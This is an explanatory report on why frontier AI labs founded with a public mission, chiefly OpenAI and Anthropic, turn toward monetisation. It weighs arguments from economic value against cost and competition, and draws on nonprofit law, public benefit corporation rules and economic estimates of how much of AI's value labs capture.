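# Why the economic value of frontier AI pulls mission-driven organisations toward monetisation

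## What monetisation means for a nonprofit or mission-driven AI lab

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several organisations that build these systems began with a declared public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a company whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both now sell access to their models and have raised large sums from investors. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after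 record IPO* (2026). OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

There are two main explanations for why mission-driven labs turn commercial. One is that powerful AI is worth so much to its users that every organisation able to build it faces pressure to sell it. The other is that this value alone has little effect, and labs turn commercial because the systems cost billions of dollars to build and because rivals are building them too.

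In this report, monetisation means turning a technology into income or into claims on income that can be sold, whether by charging users, selling shares or reorganising as a business. Commercial pressure is a standing incentive to choose what earns more money, and an organisation can face it without giving in. A mission-driven organisation has founding documents that put a public purpose above returns to owners. It need not legally be a nonprofit, but whether it is one greatly affects what it can sell.

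### What a nonprofit may and may not do

A nonprofit may make a profit. It can charge for its work, take in more than it spends, and keep the surplus. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, distinguishes nonprofits by the "nondistribution constraint", which bars them from paying their surplus to the people who control them, such as members, directors or officers. A nonprofit must put the surplus back into its work. It may still pay reasonable wages, rent and interest, because these are payments for labour, buildings and loans rather than shares of the profit.

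Hansmann also argued that such an organisation is useful when buyers or donors cannot judge what they are getting. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad, for example, will not see whether the food arrives. A seller who could pocket the savings would have a motive to skimp, and the nondistribution constraint removes much of that motive. He called this problem contract failure, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, still presents it as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. The theory fits an AI lab rather well, because hardly anyone outside a lab can check its promise to handle a dangerous technology with care.

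A nonprofit cannot distribute its surplus to owners. This rule makes it easier to trust, but it also prevents it from selling shares, because a share is a claim on future surplus. It must therefore fund itself from gifts, loans and whatever surplus it has saved.

The nondistribution constraint binds the nonprofit itself, but a nonprofit may own part of a company whose other shareholders collect profits in the ordinary way. Only the money that reaches the nonprofit must be used for its purpose. OpenAI got around the constraint this way, and the arrangement can make a nonprofit very rich on paper. OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in grants that year, though it had held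 its stake in that form only since late October.

### Five steps that people call "going commercial"

Someone who complains that a lab has gone commercial may have any of five things in mind:

1. It charges for access.
2. It takes investors' money.
3. It pays staff in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares.
4. It changes its legal form.
5. It lets revenue decide what it builds and when it releases it.

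An organisation can do some of these without doing the rest.

**Charging for access** is the least demanding form of monetisation, because an organisation only has to set a price. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* gives two present-day nonprofits as examples: ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and AAA, a federation of American and Canadian motor clubs with more than 59 million members. ProPublica gives its journalism away and lives mainly on donations. AAA has for generations charged its members dues in return for roadside help, without selling shares. Hansmann called organisations like ProPublica donative and those like AAA commercial, and he counted both as full nonprofits.

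A lab can **take investors' money** well before it has anything to sell. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, whose backers included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and no commercial product. It said it would work only on new AI technologies, and would decide how investors would earn a return once it had created safe AGI.

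A lab can also take money without handing over control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator before listing, describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries the usual financial rights but almost no votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

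**Paying staff in equity** usually accompanies outside investment, but it is a separate choice. A firm owned entirely by its employees pays in shares without having outside investors, and a company that has outside investors can still withhold shares from particular people. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement offered employees "startup-like equity" but let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Transformer reported in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took no equity when the company reorganised in 2025. Equity gives the people who build the systems a personal interest in the share price, and a listing lets them sell their shares for cash. Dina (2026), in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*,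 reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

Changing legal form may change a lab less than the headlines suggest. When OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it already had paying users, outside investors and employees with equity. The reorganisation changed the terms on which investors held their stakes. Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, so it could sell products, take outside investment and issue shares to staff without converting.

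**Letting revenue decide** what to build and when to release it is the step that critics mostly care about, and it is by far the hardest to observe. Outsiders can look up prices and shareholders more easily than they can learn how a board weighed a launch date. An organisation can sell its technology and still intend to keep money out of such decisions. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse to license anything if doing so went against the mission. This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders understood the distinction in 2019, but weak evidence about what they did later, when far more money was at stake.

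Formal powers are a little firmer than intentions. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release on safety grounds, but it is unclear whether the Foundation would do so if it meant losing a lot of revenue. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece written with Orson Aguilar, objects that the company's articles of incorporation never define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition critical of the restructuring, but the gap is real, because leaving a power's scope undefined invites disputes when someone tries to use it.

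It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is showing restraint or waiting for a better market. In September, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI would not rush to go public. By December 1, OpenAI had moved its expected listing into 2027. It had also cut the target for its current fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped, EconoTimes reported.

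A nonprofit can base its decisions on revenue even if it has never had an investor. A nonprofit hospital does this when it closes its maternity ward because the ward loses money.

The steps are linked. A nonprofit that wants to sell shares must first convert or set up a company that can issue them, and investors who have bought shares will eventually want the company to charge customers. But a cause that explains one step need not explain the others. The high value of AI to users is a much more obvious reason to charge them than to remove a limit on investors' returns.

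### Capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations

Two legal forms come up repeatedly in the history of these labs, and both sit somewhere between a nonprofit and an ordinary company.

OpenAI invented the capped-profit company because, it said in 2019, no existing structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

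If an investor puts in an amount *I*, the return is capped at *m* times the investment, and the stake would have paid *R* without a cap, the investor receives the smaller of *R* and *mI*, and the nonprofit receives anything left over. Someone who invested $10 million at a cap of 100 times could collect at most $1 billion. If the stake paid $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it paid $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

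The cap limited an investor's payout only if the company succeeded on a scale that very few companies reach. Below that point, a capped investor had the same reason as any other shareholder to want more revenue, so the cap did little to weaken ordinary commercial pressure. Other terms were meant to restrain it. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial stake.

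OpenAI later argued in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors wanted conventional equity when providing capital at the scale it now needed. The 2025 reorganisation removed the caps on investors' returns.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that may pay its stockholders dividends, with no limit on what they earn. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors of a conventional corporation may weigh the interests of workers or the public only so far as this serves stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). By contrast, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public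 benefit named in its charter.

The statute's requirement to "balance" does not, on its face, demand very much. It sets no weights, and a director meets the duty with any informed and disinterested decision except one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it chooses the objectives and the standards of measurement itself, and it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

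Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold to $2 million. On its first day of trading, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, so a 2% stake would have been worth more than $40 billion. People without shares still cannot sue, although the company's stated benefit is to humanity.

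In a conventional corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule known as the *Revlon* duty. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of a PBC have no such duty (summarised by the corporate law firm Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower had let two lenders convert debt into shares, which would raise their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the committee behind the deal had passed over alternatives worth more to them.

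That protects a board that wants to turn down a rich offer for the sake of its mission, but it does not oblige directors to use their judgment for the public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point about Anthropic in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), saying that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

It has also become easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve converting to or from the form, as Cooley notes. Nonprofits face a stricter outside check because state attorneys general police charitable assets. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could complete its 2025 reorganisation.

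As of late 2026, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the reorganisation closed and can appoint and replace the company's directors. Anthropic is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Ai2 and EleutherAI are nonprofit research organisations. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014, and EleutherAI grew out of an online community of volunteers.

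## The argument that economic value makes commercial pressure unavoidable

Many commentators think AI labs were always going to turn commercial. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* argues that AI companies will maximise their shareholders' returns up to the limits set by law, and that when profit conflicts with a company's own principles, "profit will win every time". The economist Luigi Zingales drew a similar lesson from OpenAI in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast, saying that charters, attorneys general, lawsuits and fiduciary duties "all crumble in front of billions of dollars".

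Neither of these conclusions comes with a step-by-step account of how economic value creates commercial pressure. The argument below is a reconstruction from what critics and the labs have written, and no single author has published it in this form.

1. Buyers will pay a great deal for powerful AI.
2. The organisation that makes it can capture part of what they would pay.
3. Someone able to move the organisation wants the money, or wants what the money buys.
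4. No rule or loyalty reliably cancels that want.
5. So the organisation will face lasting commercial pressure.

If money is available, someone with influence over the lab wants it, and nothing stops them wanting it, then the lab is under commercial pressure for as long as all three remain true. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

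Premise 2 needs its own evidence, because competition can push prices down towards cost and leave most of the value with users. Premise 3 applies to more than chief executives, because engineers who could resign and a cloud company that could withhold its computers can also change what a lab does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls such parties "superstakeholders" when they also hold large claims on the lab's future profits, and treats them as a bigger threat to the mission than ordinary shareholders. A researcher with no interest in personal wealth also satisfies premise 3 if she wants more computing power.

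Premise 4 could mean that the desire for money survives whatever rules a lab adopts, or that this desire eventually determines what the lab does. Under OpenAI's 2019 voting rule, for example, directors with a financial stake could want the money as much as before, but they could not vote on decisions where that stake might conflict with the mission. The first reading is almost certainly true, and it is enough to support the conclusion about pressure.

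Loyalty can outweigh money for a while. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, told the Chicago Booth Review podcast that in OpenAI's early days Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted because they cared how AI would develop. But those researchers gave up part of a salary and did not have to turn down shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

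### Present demand and expected value

Premise 1 covers two different causes. Customers may be willing to pay for AI now, or investors may expect someone to pay a great deal for it later.

OpenAI had no commercial product when it took its first investors in 2019, so they were betting on a huge future payoff rather than existing customer demand. A 1% chance of $1 trillion has an expected value of $10 billion, even for a company with no customers. The day after the announcement, Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* summarised the pitch as a claim that success would bring in far more than 100 times the money invested.

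OpenAI capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. If investors had a 1% chance of reaching the cap and would otherwise lose everything, their expected payout would equal what they put in. The cap was generous only if success was considerably more likely than that, so Zingales was a little unfair to the investors when he called it an almost infinite return.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims when Microsoft decided to invest (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech told O'Brien that AI investment was risky in those years but is no longer speculative. He compared investing now to building a car factory ahead of demand, once you know that people want the car.

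Expected value mainly influences people who hold or want shares in a lab, and that influence can disappear when a forecast changes. Present demand affects the lab through its sales, and would still do so if its share price halved. The number of people who use ChatGPT today therefore does little to explain why OpenAI took on investors in 2019.

OpenAI's goal is tied unusually closely to market value. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers would pay for such a system almost by definition, so OpenAI cannot reach its goal without building something of enormous market value. Premise 1 is therefore nearly guaranteed for a lab that succeeds on these terms.

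The definition does not settle who should get the money. OpenAI originally planned to exclude AGI from its investors' claims. For years, its partnership with Microsoft included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under a 2023 agreement, according to documents reported by The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that this condition was in addition to the Charter's test of outperforming people at valuable work.

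Investors had to be able to collect their returns before the AGI clause could end those returns. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they agreed new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect.

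### Temptation, mission and selection

Value could put pressure on a lab in three ways, and different evidence would count against each.

The simplest explanation is that the people in charge see how much money they could make and want it. Zingales, for example, thinks OpenAI's real aim is to make money. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) argues more generally that the potential for enormous profit has challenged technology organisations' commitments to responsible AI. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, the former directors Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance is not enough to protect the public under the pressure of profit incentives. They knew the company from the inside, but they had also lost a dispute there. They were on the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within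 days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

If people with nothing to gain pushed for revenue as hard as people with shares, that would be strong evidence against temptation as the explanation. Altman's lack of equity in the 2025 reorganisation is only weak evidence of this, because many of his colleagues held shares and running a very large company brings power and status even without them. Comparing people with and without a stake who faced the same decision at the same lab would provide better evidence.

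A lab whose leaders did not care about money could still face pressure to earn it, because earning might serve the mission. On this view, a lab can influence how AI develops only if it works at the frontier, which is expensive but which customers and investors will pay for. OpenAI accepted much of this reasoning in its Charter, where it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough without technical leadership. Irpan reported that OpenAI's defenders in 2019 saw the for-profit arm as a "necessary evil" if the lab was to have a credible chance of building AGI and a say in policy.

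Anthropic makes the case most directly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it allows research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) similarly says that OpenAI is buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is still "relatively small" because it believes in universal prosperity.

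Labs have published the argument that their mission gives them a reason to seek revenue, though they have an obvious interest in believing it. The argument also weakens the usual safeguard of binding a lab to its mission, because such a rule will not remove a desire for revenue that comes from the mission.

This version of the argument fails if labs with little income can do equally important safety research, or if commercial work uses up the researchers and computers it was meant to pay for. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is a useful test of sincerity, because a lab that earned money only for the sake of its mission would keep it even if its investors lost a great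 deal of money.

Selection can leave only revenue-earning labs at the frontier, even if no lab changes its mind about its mission. Suppose two labs each begin with $100 million a year. One sells its models, and its budget triples every year. The other relies on donations, and its budget grows by half every year. After four years the first has $8.1 billion and the second has about $506 million, a ratio of 16 to 1. In general, if the two budgets grow by factors of *a* and *b* each year, the ratio after *t* years is (*a*/*b*)^*t*. If frontier systems cost anything like the larger budget, the donation-funded lab has dropped out of the frontier even though it has stayed faithful to its founding documents.

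The selection argument in this pure form is a reconstruction. The closest published statement is *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with a section headed "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier". But the main reason it gives is that investors and suppliers of computing power have strong leverage over each lab, and such leverage changes labs rather than replacing them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also look beyond individual labs, and blame a growth-oriented economy in which competition, profit and speed drive AI development.

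A lab that earned very little and stayed at the frontier for years would refute the selection argument. So would cheap methods that let poorer labs keep catching up, or a donor or government willing to match what customers pay. OpenAI's history is a poor example of selection, because OpenAI changed its own form and no commercial rival pushed it out of the frontier. Its leaders may have made the change because they expected to fall behind otherwise, but in that case the fear of selection acted through their judgement about what the mission required.

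### Why pressure need not end in surrender

The argument shows at most that a lab will face lasting pressure, not that it will give in. Popular accounts often confuse the two. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, Quartz's *Water is wet. Grass is green* presented it as remarkable that anyone had believed the nonprofit structure would last.

The labs' unusual structures make sense only if a lab can face commercial pressure without giving in to it. Leading labs adopted these structures to protect a social purpose from the pressure to maximise profit, according to an article in ProMarket. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors who want profits, but let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. Fried and Reiter consider the resulting tension deep and "potentially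 unmanageable", but their view leaves open the possibility that the guardians will sometimes win.

To conclude that labs will give in to commercial pressure, one must also assume that every safeguard eventually fails. The best argument for this assumption is probably that pressure a lab can easily resist in any one year may still be hard to resist for decades. For example, if a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing each year and a lab cannot restore it once it fails, its chance of surviving 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

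The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but it can change when people strengthen a safeguard or use it for another purpose. Chan Loui said that OpenAI rewrote its legal purpose around 2020 to commit itself explicitly to safe and beneficial AI, and that someone she asked described the change as a deliberate response to incidents in which people had taken risks. But Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new members of OpenAI's nonprofit board are putting the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors.

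The few precedents are not very encouraging. Fortune (2026) counted only three for-profit companies that have ever had mission guardians able to override investors. One failed badly, one had already been through a major crisis, and the third had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Three cases cannot show that such companies inevitably give in to commercial pressure, and filing for a listing does not in itself mean that a company has done so.

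Most of the writers cited here distrust the rules that labs write for themselves, but even the pessimists usually think that some rule could work. The Financial Times piece allows for the limits set by law. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to build effective regulation. Zingales said that everything crumbles, but he also argued that California's attorney general could remove OpenAI's directors and appoint people who would take the risks seriously. An article in Lawfare concluded from the failure of OpenAI's board that the people responsible for the mission should be better insulated from both the profit motive and the company's ordinary hierarchy.

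### The rival explanation: cost and competition

According to the rival explanation, labs turn commercial when the cost of staying at the frontier outgrows what donors will give and competition leaves them no time to wait. OpenAI's founders already knew in 2015 that powerful AI would be extremely valuable, yet they set up a nonprofit. Since that value existed both before and after OpenAI turned commercial, it cannot explain why the change happened when it did.

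A church may own valuable land in a city centre for a century and sell it only when the roof begins to fail. There is a buyer because the land is valuable, but the church sells at that point because it needs money for repairs.

Testimony at the Musk trial fits this account fairly well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, told the jury that the founders began discussing a for-profit company after their system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, when they realised that progress would need "a big computer". In 2018 Musk wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would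 license some of its technology instead. O'Brien concluded that how much the profit motive mattered remains in dispute, but that the costs clearly constrained what OpenAI could do.

Bethany McLean, a journalist who co-hosts the podcast with Zingales, tentatively argued that competition creates the pressure. She suggested that OpenAI's founders once believed they were far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else, but then lost that ability. If OpenAI shut down, others would carry on. Quartz wrote of inevitability but came close to the same position, since the reasons it gave were better-funded rivals, researchers leaving for real equity, and SoftBank's threat to cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured. None of these sources claims that value has almost no effect by itself, so that strong form of the rival thesis is also a reconstruction.

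Labs accept high costs and face rivals because people expect frontier AI to be valuable. Nobody would spend billions on a technology they expected to be worthless, and Google would not compete to build it. But we cannot predict from value alone which labs will turn commercial or when. The cost explanation allows more definite predictions. Labs should turn commercial after their costs jump or their rivals pull ahead, and a lab whose research stays cheap should be able to remain a nonprofit even if its results are valuable.

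Separating the versions of the value argument resolves much of the disagreement. The mission version depends on the frontier being expensive, and the selection version depends on there being competitors. Askell and Carlsmith come close to conceding this when they write that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with less commercial pressure. Only temptation could affect a lab with a full endowment and no rivals, so the temptation and cost explanations differ about that imaginary lab. Zingales would presumably expect its leaders to pursue the money anyway, whereas on the cost explanation they would have little reason to.

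The cost explanation accounts less well for the terms on which labs raise money. In early 2025 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that it needed far more capital. Zingales objected that investors could already earn 100 times their money, and that the nonprofit's control would reduce their returns only when the profitable course was bad for humanity. In those cases, he said, investors should not have control. He overlooked the more innocent possibility that investors simply disliked a board that could dismiss a chief executive without warning. But the nonprofit kept its control in the final reorganisation, and by June 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI did need capital, but it did not need to end the nonprofit's control to raise it.

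## How much of what people would pay a lab can capture

How much of AI's value a lab can capture depends largely on what its competitors charge.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product rather than go without it. Suppose a student would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20. She gains $30, which economists call her consumer surplus. If the company spends $5 a month to serve her, it makes a profit of $15. The price determines how they split the combined gain of $45.

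### A worked example

Suppose ten million people might use a service, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $200 a month. Each user costs $20 a month to serve. At a monthly price of *p* dollars, 10 million × (200 − *p*)/200 people buy, and the seller makes *p* − 20 dollars a month on each.

Total profit is zero at a price of $20, where the seller makes nothing on each customer, and at $200, where nobody buys. It peaks halfway between, at $110. A single seller with one price for everyone would therefore charge $110, serve 4.5 million people and earn $405 million a month. Those customers value the service at $155 on average, so they gain an average of $45 each, or $202.5 million a month in total.

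If several companies sell the same service, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, until the price falls to $20 and none of them makes a profit. Nine million people then buy the service and gain $810 million a month between them. People value it as much as before, but a lab no longer has a financial reason to sell it.

A single seller that knew what each person would pay could charge everyone a different price and take the whole $810 million.

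| Market | Price | Users | Monthly profit | Monthly consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one price | $110 | 4.5 million | $405 million | $202.5 million |
| Sellers competing down to cost | $20 | 9 million | $0 | $810 million |
| One seller, a price for each user | $20 to $200 | 9 million | $810 million | $0 |

AI labs cannot know what each customer would pay, but free versions, subscription tiers and usage-based charges let them partly match their prices to it. Labs also have to pay for developing their models, a cost the example leaves out. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of serving each user, labs would never earn that money back, so real prices probably have to be higher if labs are to survive on sales.

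### What innovators have usually kept

In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the US economy captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns by innovating, beyond an ordinary return on its capital.

Nordhaus derived equations linking productivity growth to these extra profits and estimated them from data on American businesses outside farming, rather than following individual inventions. If innovators keep most of the gains from better technology, profits should rise when productivity grows quickly, but if competition passes the gains on to customers, prices should fall instead. He found that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, and that their share then shrank by about 20% a year.

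A simplified calculation shows how 7% can become roughly 2%. Suppose society benefits from an innovation forever, the innovator's share of the benefit starts at 7% and shrinks at a rate *d*, and people discount future money at a rate *r*. The innovator's share of the total value is then 0.07 × *r*/(*r* + *d*). If *d* is 20% and *r* is 10%, that share is 2.3%. If *r* is 5%, it falls to 1.4%, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to later years, when the innovator keeps almost nothing.

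Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, added estimates for major industries and again found that producers kept only a minuscule fraction of the value of their innovations. He blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on the "alchemist fallacy". An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich at today's gold price, but the price will collapse once everyone else learns how to do it.

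His 2% is an average over half a century, so a few companies may have kept much more. It counts only profits, so it leaves out anything innovators earned through high salaries. It also relies on productivity statistics, which tend to miss much of the benefit of new products. Correcting for that would probably make the innovators' share smaller.

A small share can still be an enormous sum. But if Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, it would have to create about $91 trillion of value to be worth the $2 trillion it briefly reached on its first day of trading. That is nearly three years of American economic output. Investors may expect AI to be that valuable, or expect Anthropic to keep far more than innovators usually do. They may also be mistakenly valuing AI's work at today's prices, which would fall if AI made that work abundant.

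In his 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece explained why some innovators keep more of the value they create than others. He called an innovation appropriable to the extent that its maker can keep the returns from it. This depends on how well patents, copyright or secrecy protect the innovation, and on whether a competitor could copy it from a written description or would need experience that is hard to write down.

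Teece also stressed that an innovator needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and repair services, to get a product to customers. If an innovation is easy to copy, the owners of these assets often make more money than the inventor. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s, but it lacked the sales and service organisation that American hospitals needed. General Electric and other competitors caught up, and EMI left the business within a decade.

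Frontier labs are quite well placed to rely on secrecy. A lab can keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own servers and sell only access to the model. It has much less control over the knowledge its researchers take with them when they leave for a competitor.

Labs look weaker on complementary assets. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Buyers and distributors of that size can bargain for a good part of the gains, as EMI's competitors did with their sales networks.

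### What users gain from generative AI

Economists have begun to measure how much of the value of generative AI goes to its users. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random.

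The economists used the number of users who said they would keep their access at each amount to estimate willingness to accept, the least a person would take to go without the tools. Someone who gives up a paid subscription also saves its price, so the amount she asks for is already net of what she pays and can serve as a measure of her consumer surplus.

In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50 to go without AI for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With about 115 million American users, that implies a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate, using a forecast by the research firm Gartner, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned $14.2 billion in global consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025.

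An earlier estimate by the same group showed a similar gap, with an American consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024 against about $7 billion in US revenue for the main providers, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Avinash Collis, one of the economists, calculated that users received about 93% of the gains. The remaining 7% was revenue, from which the companies still had to pay their costs, so their profit was an even smaller share.

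These surveys fit Nordhaus's finding that most of the benefit goes to users, but they do not show how much more a lab could charge. People often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a user who turns down $500 to go without chatbots for a month may be unwilling to pay $500 for a month of access.

The survey measured how much people would want to be paid to give up all AI tools at once, which is a bigger problem for anyone using it to judge a single lab. Someone who would want $124.50 to give up all of them might want very little to give up ChatGPT alone, since she could switch to Gemini. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools. They suggest that the average user may find it easy to substitute one tool for another. In that case, no lab could capture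 much of the surplus unless its rivals raised their prices too.

The surplus could also be larger than the estimate. About 12% of respondents rejected even the highest offer, $500, and the calculation did not count any value above that amount. It also excluded the profits of businesses that use AI. But the answers were hypothetical, and people who take online surveys may use AI more than others do.

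The benefit is spread very unevenly among users. In March 2026, half of them would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11.40, less than a tenth of the average. This helps to settle a dispute between two economists. Paul Krugman has argued that AI brings hardly any benefit to ordinary Americans, and Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had basically ignored the benefits to consumers. The total gain is large, as Smith believes, but Krugman is closer to the truth about the typical user.

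Uneven demand also changes how a lab should set its prices. In Collis's figures for 2024, 42.1% of users would have turned down $20 to give up generative AI for a month, and 12.2% would have turned down $400. If people would really pay these amounts, a single seller charging everyone $20 would take in $8.42 per user in the market, while one charging $400 would take in $48.80 despite losing almost nine in ten of them. A lab therefore has good reason to serve most people cheaply or for free and seek its income from the heaviest users.

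The surplus has kept growing, though more slowly. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* put it at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, and the value to each user fell slightly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Labs already receive a great deal of money. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $16.96 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both figures were nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure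 Commitments* (2026).

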